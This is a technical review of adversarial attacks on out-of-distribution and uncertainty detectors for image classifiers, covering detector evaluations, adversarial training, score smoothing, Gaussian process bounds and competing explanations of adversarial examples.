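The conditions above cover only attacks whose goal is to hide a misclassification. An attacker may also start from an OOD image and try to make it look familiar. Any label the classifier assigns is then wrong, so only the conditions on the score and the budget matter. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, add the opposite goal of raising the uncertainty of ordinary inputs. In a hospital, such an attack could swamp doctors with scans that don't need review.

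Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector, so the attack is static. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these. The perfect-knowledge test matters most, because a detector that withstands it also withstands the other two. Testing with limited knowledge is still useful for finding out whether keeping the parameters and training data secret helps.

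The perturbation budget needs a size and a way of measuring it. A limit of 8/255 on each colour value allows a total Euclidean change of up to 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image. The budget must also be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, criticises a detector by Raghuram and colleagues that reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits within a Euclidean budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace the original image with one of a different digit, so the attack in that test must have been far from the strongest possible.

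The developer has to set the threshold on held-out clean data before the attack. Borji tested a Mahalanobis detector that used a separate covariance matrix for each class. The detector seemed to resist attacks when its threshold came from the same data used to fit it, but its actual false alarm rate was 77%, so it caught attacks only because it flagged most images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

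### Ten detectors re-tested

Carlini and Wagner applied these standards to ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a useful amount only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested was the kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against a static attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from. Feinman and colleagues got a better result against the same type of attack by combining kernel density with dropout uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner found that dropout alone detected 95% of these static attacks, so dropout may account for most of that better result.

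On handwritten digits, the density score did detect the static attack. Carlini and Wagner then required each adversarial example to have a higher density than half of the training images. They still found examples that the detector accepted, but the average Euclidean size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice.

Hiding the defender's training images from the attacker did not protect the density score. In a further test, the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%, yet the attack succeeded with perturbations of the same size. A density estimate averages over many examples, so an attacker with a modest sample from the same source can approximate it well.

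The dropout score held up best. An initial attack on the classifier and the score together left 60% of the adversarial examples detectable, because the scale of the quantity it tried to minimise varied too much for the search to work. An attack that minimised a better-chosen quantity succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed perturbations about five times as large as before, though they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

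They also traced one detector's apparent success to a quirk of the data. The detector used principal component analysis of the pixels, the linear counterpart of kernel PCA. It separated adversarial digits from clean ones using the directions in which training images vary least. These directions correspond mostly to pixels at the border, which are nearly always black in clean digits and slightly lighter after an attack. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the same analysis found no difference between adversarial and clean images.

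### Making OOD images look familiar

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) tested the second goal on SNGP, DUQ, DUE and deep ensembles. They assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge and counted an image as rejected if the model's confidence was below 0.9. For the digit models, which were LeNet-5s, the OOD images were letters from the notMNIST dataset and the attack budget was 0.1 per pixel. For the CIFAR-10 models, which were ResNet-18s, the OOD images were house numbers and the budget was 0.016, or about 4/255. The table gives the share of OOD images rejected.

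| Model | Letters, unaltered | Letters, attacked | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| DUQ | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| DUE | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| SNGP | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

All four methods rejected fewer images under attack, but no ranking held across the datasets. DUE was the most robust method on house numbers and the least robust on letters. DUQ's 0.72 on house numbers, measured at the small attack budget, fell to 0.13 when the budget was doubled and to 0.04 when it was doubled again.

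Some of the apparent robustness probably reflects a weak attack. At the largest budget, the deep ensemble rejected 76% of the attacked house numbers, compared with 53% of the unaltered ones. A well-optimised attack cannot get worse as the budget grows, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed. The rejection rate more likely rose because Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles in a single step, which can overshoot, than because each dataset has its own best budget, as they suggest. DUE's rejection rate also rose slightly between the two larger budgets, from 80% to 82%, so its result on house numbers may be too favourable as well.

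The comparison has two other weaknesses. A confidence threshold of 0.9 can produce a different false alarm rate for each model, and the paper doesn't report how many in-distribution images each one rejected. The researchers also rescaled outputs that were not probabilities so that they added up to 1. For DUQ, this removes any sign that an input is far from every class. If an input's kernel values for two classes are 0.02 and 0.001, it is far from both, but rescaling turns those values into 0.95 and 0.05, and the input passes the 0.9 threshold.

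Ledda and colleagues attacked DUQ's distance score directly. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 600 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 900 from CIFAR-100. Even small perturbations of the CIFAR-100 images made the score much less useful. DUQ is easy to attack because the distance to the nearest class centroid determines both the label and the uncertainty. Moving an input's features towards a centroid strengthens the prediction of that class and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker faces no trade-off. Larger perturbations did not ruin the score completely, perhaps because the attack could not move the features of some OOD images very close to a centroid.

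Deep ensembles were the least robust method in the same study, and dropout was the most robust. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ensemble tended to reject ordinary CIFAR-10 images before the altered CIFAR-100 ones. This result came from a many-step attack, and it supports the view that Zeng and colleagues' single-step attack understated how vulnerable ensembles are.

### A Mahalanobis detector before and after it becomes the target

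Borji's altered photographs, which softmax confidence failed to flag, show how much better a distance score can do when the attacker doesn't know about it, and how quickly it can lose that advantage. Unlike with ordinary adversarial examples, the network still gives each altered photograph its original label. In a pilot, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered images, so a detector should flag them.

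At a false alarm rate of 5%, a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 flagged 100% of these images, compared with 70% of house numbers. Borji then repeated the attack, this time also targeting the Mahalanobis distance, and detection fell to 0%. The network kept the original label for at least 99% of the images, and the perturbations stayed almost the same size, with a Euclidean length of about 12. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on different data, also flagged none of them. The attacker therefore needed to know the type of detector, but not its parameters.

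Other distance scores did no better. Detection fell to 0% for Mahalanobis scores with shared or separate class covariances, at both layers tested. A nearest-neighbour score based on the angle between feature vectors never flagged the images, even when the attack took no detector into account. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43% to 50% of the untargeted images, so its perfect result on the ResNet-18 depended partly on that network.

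The experiment sets a minimum size for the perturbation, whereas an ordinary attack sets a maximum. This gives the attacker many ways to evade the detector. The fall from 100% to 0% is strong evidence against relying on distance scores to catch images deliberately made to evade them, but it does not show how well the scores would work if perturbations were limited to a smaller size, such as 2/255.

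### Why a robust detector would imply a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2 on at least the same share of inputs. This limits how much easier robust detection can be than robust classification, even though a detector only has to flag a problem and need not recover the correct label.

Here the system counts as robust on an image if it accepts the clean version with the correct label and, for every perturbation within ε, either flags the result or still labels it correctly. Suppose that this holds for ε = 8, in any measure of distance, and that an attacker moves an image by up to 4. The new classifier works as follows:

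1. Run the original system on the altered image and, if it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it flags the image, search all images within a distance of 4 for one that the system accepts.
3. Use the label of that image.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the clean original is within 4 of the altered image and the system accepts it. Any accepted image the search finds is at most 4 from the altered image, and so at most 8 from the original. The system never accepts a wrong label within that distance of the original, so the label is correct.

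The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. For the usual measures of distance, the reverse also holds, so a robust classifier can be turned into a detector that is robust at twice the distance. Suppose a classifier is robust up to a distance of 4, and a detector flags any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within 4. The detector cannot accept an altered image with the wrong label at a distance of 8 from the original, because the midpoint between the two images would need the wrong label for the detector to accept the altered image and the right label for the classifier to be robust. However, this detector also flags clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

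Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within a given distance is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr instead uses the result to check published claims. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the robustness carries over only partly to new ones. If a detector's claimed robustness implies a classifier far better than any known one, then either the detector is a breakthrough or, more probably, its evaluation used too weak an attack.

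To make the comparison, Tramèr converts each paper's figures into a minimum robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − miss rate − classification error

On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a false alarm rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% at a Euclidean budget of 4, and the classifier's error was 5%. Together, these rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier can reach 56% at a budget of 2, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

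Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' detector implied a robust accuracy of 43%, where the best classifier had 36%. A 2018 Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues implied 81%, against 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. His check therefore shows that the results are poor estimates of what the detectors would catch against an attacker who adapts, not that the results themselves were wrong.

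Certified methods come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, and their detection and classification results match the theory closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem concerns hidden misclassifications. It assumes a clean image that the system labels correctly, so it places no such limit on how well a detector can resist attempts to make OOD images look familiar.

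### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains the network to label the altered image correctly. A ten-step search adds about ten forward and backward passes through the network to each training step. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images. Borji's adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly labelled only 74% of a set of clean images, all of which the ordinary network had labelled correctly.

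Zeng and colleagues tested adversarially trained ensembles. An ensemble trained with a budget of 0.031 rejected 98% of the unaltered house numbers. As the attack budget grew from 0.016 to 0.063, it rejected 90%, 80% and then 70%. The ordinary ensemble rejected only 53% without any attack. However, these figures also come from the single-step attack, and the networks were trained on attacks of that kind.

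Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They used the softmax entropy of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from a public collection to detect two kinds of OOD image: handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 classes that are not in CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.82–0.84. When the attacker could change each colour value of the OOD images by up to 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.64–0.68 for five networks and 0.35 for the sixth. On digits, the attack lowered the AUROC by only 0.03–0.09.

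However, the detectors were already weak on unaltered digits. Five of the six networks had an AUROC below 0.78 on them, even though digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, ordinary ResNet-18s using softmax confidence averaged 0.907 on far OOD images, which included digits. Adversarial training may therefore largely preserve, under attack, a level of detection that an ordinary network easily exceeds when there is no attacker.

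Ledda and colleagues offer a partial explanation. With two classes, let z be the true probability of one class and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's prediction. In a simplified model of adversarial training, the best prediction for that class is

z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the network should predict 0.77. This lower confidence makes it harder for an attacker to produce a very confident prediction, but it also raises the entropy of familiar images, bringing it closer to that of OOD images.

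None of this tests a kernel score, because the public collection contains ordinary softmax networks, which have no separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025), which combines adversarial training with features arranged so that distances between them separate the classes. Averaged over six OOD datasets and six conditions (no attack and five different attacks), AUROC rose by 7.5% over the best earlier defence with CIFAR-10 as the training data and by 10.2% with CIFAR-100, while FPR95 fell by 14.9% and 17.7%.

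Many detectors are designed to flag an adversarially altered image of a cat. Li, Chang and Chen instead want the system to recognise it as a cat, because an attacker could otherwise trigger any number of false alarms. A developer has to choose between these aims before measuring robustness, since the choice determines whether flagging the image counts as a success or an error.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of perturbation used in training. Borji's large perturbations still evaded the Mahalanobis detector on an adversarially trained network that resisted 45% of ordinary attacks. For smaller perturbations, the robust networks in Ledda and colleagues' study provide a more recent reference point for Tramèr's check. The most robust one had an accuracy of 71% at 8/255, so a claim that a detector achieves much higher accuracy at 16/255 is suspect.

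### Smoothing the score

Smoothing can be added to a trained network. The detector makes several noisy copies of an input, scores each one and combines the results, so that a perturbation has to work across all the copies. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use 25 copies in a method called ROSS. It takes a base score that is higher for familiar inputs and calculates the median m over the copies, along with the typical deviation s from that median. It also needs a threshold m₀, which the medians of 95% of held-out familiar images exceed. The final score is m if m is at most m₀, and otherwise

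m₀ + (m − m₀)(1 + λ/s)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. The bonus rests on the observation that scores for OOD images tend to vary more under noise. It applies only above m₀ because some far OOD images have stable but low scores.

The bonus reorders the inputs above m₀ but doesn't move any of them across it. With m₀ as the threshold, ROSS accepts the same inputs as the median alone, so any robustness it has there comes from the median.

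The table shows AUROCs, averaged over six OOD datasets, for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 when the attacker tries to make OOD images look in-distribution. The boundary distance measures how far an input's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries.

| Base score | 2/255, base score alone | 2/255, with ROSS | 8/255, base score alone | 8/255, with ROSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.038 | 0.527 |
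| Energy | 0.552 | 0.806 | 0.032 | 0.512 |
| GEN | 0.569 | 0.788 | 0.035 | 0.543 |
| Boundary distance | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.179 | 0.588 |

The gains are large, but at an attack budget of 8/255 the smoothed scores are still little better than guessing. With GEN, the detector missed 88% of the attacked OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%. On CIFAR-100, all four smoothed scores had an AUROC below 0.5 at this budget.

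The main drawback of adding noise is weaker detection on clean images. With GEN as the base score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 under an attack of size 8/255. The recommended noise level of 0.1 gave 0.847 and 0.543. A level of 0.25 gave 0.588 and 0.505, so the detector had lost most of its value even without an attack. Computing time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, since a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies together.

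These attacks targeted the base score, not the smoothed one, so they were not fully adaptive. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, using five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, but this left the AUROC about 3 points higher than attacking the base score did. They attribute the difference to the random noise, which makes it harder to find a good direction for the attack. But the best possible attack on ROSS is at least as strong as any attack on the base score, because the attacker can choose the same perturbation. The weaker result therefore suggests that the search was poor and is little evidence of robustness. The tests included no kernel or Gaussian process score, so it is unknown how well smoothing would protect posterior variance.

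Median smoothing does provide a guarantee against much smaller perturbations. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r. The exact median score of the altered image cannot exceed the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the scores for noisy copies of the unaltered image, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and r is 0.05, that is the 69th percentile. An attacker who can change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2/255 can reach an r of 0.43, which gives the 0.99999 quantile. Estimating that quantile would take hundreds of thousands of copies, and the resulting limit would be close to the highest possible score.

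### Bounds for Gaussian processes

The output of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel changes smoothly with its input, so it is possible to calculate how far any attack must move the input to succeed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) calculate this distance for attacks that turn a confident classification into a confident but wrong one. They exclude attacks that end in an uncertain prediction, because the system can refuse to act on it. Their bound holds over the whole input space and for both known and future attacks.

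A simple version follows from the formula for the posterior mean, a weighted sum of kernel values with weights a_i = [(K + σ²I)⁻¹y]_i, where σ² is now the label noise. An RBF kernel value changes fastest at a distance of one length scale, by 0.607/l per unit of distance. Moving the input by r therefore changes the mean by at most

0.607 (r/l) Σ_i |a_i|

Suppose two training inputs, at 0 and 4, have labels −1 and 1, with a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The weights are −0.99 and 0.99, and the mean at 0 is −0.99. If the system acts only when the mean is below −0.9 or above 0.9, an attacker starting at 0 has to raise the mean to 0.9, an increase of 1.89. By the bound, the attacker must move the input by at least 1.57, while the true minimum is 3.57.

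The bound is loose because it assumes that all kernel values simultaneously change at their fastest rate in the harmful direction. With more training examples, the sum of the weights usually grows and the guarantee shrinks. Smith and colleagues therefore look for settings that strengthen their bound, including sparse approximations.

Posterior variance has a simpler guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of training examples. An attack of size r can change the posterior standard deviation by at most r/l. This limit explains why small attacks barely raise the standard deviation, and it also restricts how far an attacker can lower it. Suppose an OOD input has a variance of 0.9 and the detector accepts variances up to 0.1. The attacker must lower the standard deviation from 0.95 to 0.32, which requires moving the input by at least 0.63 length scales. The same limit applies to attempts to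 cause false alarms.

If the kernel compares features, turning this into a guarantee about pixels requires the upper Lipschitz bound L₂. With a length scale of 1, the attacker has to change the image by at least 0.63/L₂. In the earlier example of ten residual blocks, L₂ was 2.6 when each branch was tightly limited and 613 when the branches were flexible enough to learn well, which gives guaranteed distances of 0.24 and 0.001. A budget of 8/255 per colour value allows a change of up to 1.74, so neither network has a guarantee at that budget. Increasing the length scale or constraining the network further strengthens the guarantee but makes it harder to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

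## What explanations of adversarial examples imply for the detector

The bounds for Gaussian processes limit how much a small perturbation can change the posterior variance. They don't show whether an attacker can find a misclassified input that still looks familiar to the detector. That depends on why adversarial examples exist, which researchers disagree about. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about how a kernel score should respond to an altered image, which the attack results can test.

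### Low-density regions

According to one explanation, adversarial examples lie where the data distribution places almost no probability. Natural images probably occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. Training fixes the classifier's output on that surface but barely constrains it nearby. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) stress how many directions lead off the surface. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 50 independent ways, 3,022 of the 3,072 dimensions would do so. A classifier could then be accurate on the surface even though its decision boundary passes very close to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust if its training examples cover the surface densely enough.

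If this explanation is right, a density score should expose an attack even when the change is invisible. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turn the idea into a theorem. They prove that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples under two conditions:

1. The network's output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image.
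2. Its epistemic uncertainty rises quickly enough away from the training data.

In the proof, a prediction is confident if its probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The idealised network gives each training example its correct label with probability 1. Its output is continuous, so each example has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires epistemic uncertainty above 0.33, the entropy of a 0.1–0.9 split. A prediction's entropy is never smaller than its epistemic part, so predictions outside the balls cannot be confident. Any input is therefore either close to a training example and labelled like it, or too uncertain to count as adversarial. The invariances keep the network from rejecting nearly every input, because each transformed copy of a training image also has its own ball.

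The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its second condition assumes most of the conclusion. The proof also assumes that every input inside a ball should have the training example's label, even though the network's own confidence sets the size of the ball. A network that is confident over too wide an area could therefore meet both conditions and still classify a clear picture of a dog as a cat. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove that an idealised network exists.

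Real models fail both conditions to some degree. Nobody can list all the changes that preserve the content of a photograph, and a model that lacks one of these invariances rejects legitimate images. Gal and Smith consider the second condition the bigger problem. Approximate methods such as dropout leave "holes", which are regions far from the data where uncertainty is low. Gal and Smith searched for these holes and generated meaningless images that a digit classifier labelled with high confidence. A Gaussian process also fails the second condition if its kernel makes uncertainty rise too slowly.

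To test the theory on images whose true density is known, Gal and Smith trained a generator that turns two input values into an image of a digit. They generated 5,000 images of 0s, 1s and 4s by sampling the input values from a distribution they had defined. Attacks on an ordinary network lowered the density of the images, even in the first steps, which barely changed their appearance. Gal and Smith also attacked a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but too slow for large networks. The table compares the attack with random noise of the same size.

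| Network | Largest change per pixel | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Bayesian | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The attack on the Bayesian network did little more damage than noise. However, it used a new sample of the weights for every gradient, which makes the search erratic, and it was not designed to keep uncertainty low. At the larger size, noise raised the entropy almost as much as the attack did, so entropy mainly detects that something has disturbed the image.

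Attacks that target the score contradict the prediction that density will reveal adversarial examples. Most of the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made had a higher kernel density than the original images, although poor features might explain that. Poor features cannot explain the results of Grosse and colleagues, who made high-confidence, low-uncertainty adversarial examples for Gaussian processes that used the input values directly. Adversarial examples may still have low density under the true distribution of images, but a detector has only an estimate of that density, and the estimate must be smooth enough to accept new legitimate images.

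### Too much linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by

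εmn

For a CIFAR-10 image, with m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the sum changes by 4.8 because thousands of tiny changes all push it the same way. Changes of ε with random signs largely cancel, so they typically shift the sum by only 0.09 if the weights all have the same size.

The fast gradient sign method was derived from this argument, and the method's success is the main evidence for the argument. A single step with ε = 0.25 made a digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved further along the same direction, the wrong labels persisted over a long stretch of the line, which would be surprising if errors occurred only in scattered pockets. However, linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples. Gal and Smith cite work by Tanay and Griffin, who constructed linear classifiers that are not vulnerable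 to them.

An RBF unit responds only near its centre, so an RBF network's confidence should fall when an attack pushes an input a long way in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a shallow RBF network on digits. The attack made the network misclassify 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so the errors could be recognised by their low confidence. The network also assigned no class a probability above 0.5 on any of 10,000 images of random noise, whereas an ordinary network did so on 98% of them.

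However, an RBF unit on pixels generalises poorly because it responds to harmless changes as strongly as to harmful ones. If a vertical stroke is 20 pixels high and 2 wide, with ink at 1 and paper at 0, moving it two pixels sideways changes 80 pixels by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of 8.9. The attack with ε = 0.25 moves a 784-pixel digit by at most 7.0. A unit narrow enough to reject the attacked digit will therefore also reject the shifted one.

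Adding layers to the network could in principle restore the missing invariances. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, but every model that resisted attack had a high error rate even on its training data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) returns to the idea, using RBF units in the last layer and a threshold for rejecting inputs. It reports resistance to several attacks with a small loss in classification performance.

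However, an RBF output does not make the earlier layers less linear. An attacker can still use them to steer the features towards the centroid of another class, instead of pushing the features as far as possible. If the linear explanation is right, a kernel on features should catch attacks that overshoot the centroid but miss attacks that land near it. The successful attacks on DUQ fit this prediction, since they moved features towards a class centroid.

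### Errors among ordinary inputs

The low-density explanation would fail if adversarial examples also existed among typical inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which they do. The inputs are points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point lies on.

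*Adversarial Spheres* trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart, and the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The paper then searched for errors by gradient steps, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step so that its true label stayed the same and it remained as probable as any other point on that sphere. This search did find errors, on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

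The data density is the same everywhere on a sphere, so even a perfect density score would give adversarial and ordinary points equal values, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A kernel score fitted to a finite sample would vary from place to place, but only because of where the training points happened to fall.

High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Nearly all of a 500-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Suppose that a classifier's errors fill a cap around one pole. A cap covering even a small share of the surface has to extend almost to the equator, which puts it close to nearly every point. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that a cap is the best case, since no other arrangement of the same size keeps errors further away on average. Gilmer and colleagues use this result to derive a limit that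 holds for any classifier. For a classifier that is correct with probability p in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises it to about 0.21. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for a class of any shape on the sphere. If the class is not too small, almost every point on the sphere is a short step away from it.

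Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the spheres have no feature that could reveal tampering. They are more cautious about real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. Geometry alone does not force errors to be that close, so digit classifiers have room to improve. The result on the spheres proves that density can fail as a detector, but it does not prove that density must fail on photographs.

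Gal and Smith reply that the network in this experiment lacks the rotational invariance the task requires, since the correct label depends only on a point's distance from the centre. A network with this invariance built in needs only one training point from each sphere, because every other point on that sphere is a rotated copy of it. It makes no errors on the spheres, so any remaining adversarial examples would have to lie off the spheres, where uncertainty could reveal them. A Bayesian network without this invariance would also have no adversarial examples on the spheres, but only because it would reject nearly every point it had not seen in training.

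This is a good answer for the spheres, where one rule covers the whole task. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, remarks that a person would not need a million points to notice that they all lie at a distance of 1 or 1.3 from the centre. Photographs have no such rule, so a developer cannot build in all the invariances the answer depends on. A kernel on learned features has only the invariances the network learned in training.

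### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a different reason why an altered image may look normal to a detector. They use "feature" for any function of an image, including patterns too faint for people to notice. To avoid confusion with a network's activations, these functions are called cues here. With labels y of −1 and 1 and cues scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a cue f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

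E[y f(x)] > 0

A cue is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. A useful cue that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile. Ordinary training rewards useful cues whether or not they are fragile.

The main experiment tests whether fragile cues are useful on their own:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class for it, such as "cat".
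2. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network only on images altered and relabelled in this way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| How the new label was chosen | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
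| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. The version with a fixed rule is more convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network can reach 43.7% only if the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in images of real cats. Ilyas and colleagues note that with random labels, a small part of the accuracy comes from robust cues that leak into the perturbations.

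A kernel score is unlikely to detect an attack that works this way. The perturbation gives the image of a dog some of the cues that the network uses to recognise cats, so its features move close to those of the real cats in the training set, and its kernel score is high. Static attacks are sometimes easy to detect because they exaggerate these cues beyond the range found in real images. In Feinman and colleagues' experiments, the attack that continued past the decision boundary lowered the estimated density of nearly all the images. An attacker can avoid this by stopping when the cues reach a level typical of real images.

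The altered image still contains the robust cues of a dog, and a detector might catch the contradiction. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* criticises networks on just this point, because they give confident answers when fine detail and overall shape disagree. How visible the contradiction is depends on how many other features the score includes. Suppose that dogs and cats differ in two independent features, one robust and one fragile:

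| | Dog mean | Cat mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust feature | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fragile feature | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The fragile feature separates the classes by 4 standard deviations and the robust one by 3. An attacker starts at the dog mean and raises the fragile feature by 0.4, which brings it to the cat mean. Under the best classifier, the probability of "cat" goes from almost 0 to 0.97. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the cat mean is 9, all of it due to the robust feature. With only these two features, a detector would flag the input, because 95% of cats have a squared distance below 6. But in a network with 510 further independent features, the squared distance of an ordinary cat averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so the robust feature's contribution of 9 is almost impossible to detect.

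Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two Gaussian classes. The classifier is vulnerable because the attacker's budget limits Euclidean distance, while the classifier's output depends on Mahalanobis distance, so a step that is small in Euclidean distance can be large in Mahalanobis distance. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in every direction. Adversarial training has a similar effect because it makes the classifier treat the fragile direction as noisier than it is.

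The same reasoning counts against every uncertainty estimate, including those from ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes. If the estimate depends on cues that an attacker can change, an attacker who includes the estimate in the search can change those cues too. The problem should be worst when one number, such as softmax confidence, serves as both the prediction and the uncertainty, because any search for a strong prediction also reduces the uncertainty. Ensembles offer limited protection because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile cues. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve digit classifiers, and an attack on the whole ensemble caused errors on 91.1% of images.

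This argument explains why a score should be vulnerable but not how much extra effort the attack takes. A separate score adds a second condition that the attacker's search must satisfy, which can make the attack substantially harder. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations almost twice as large to deceive both the classifier and the density score as to deceive the classifier alone.

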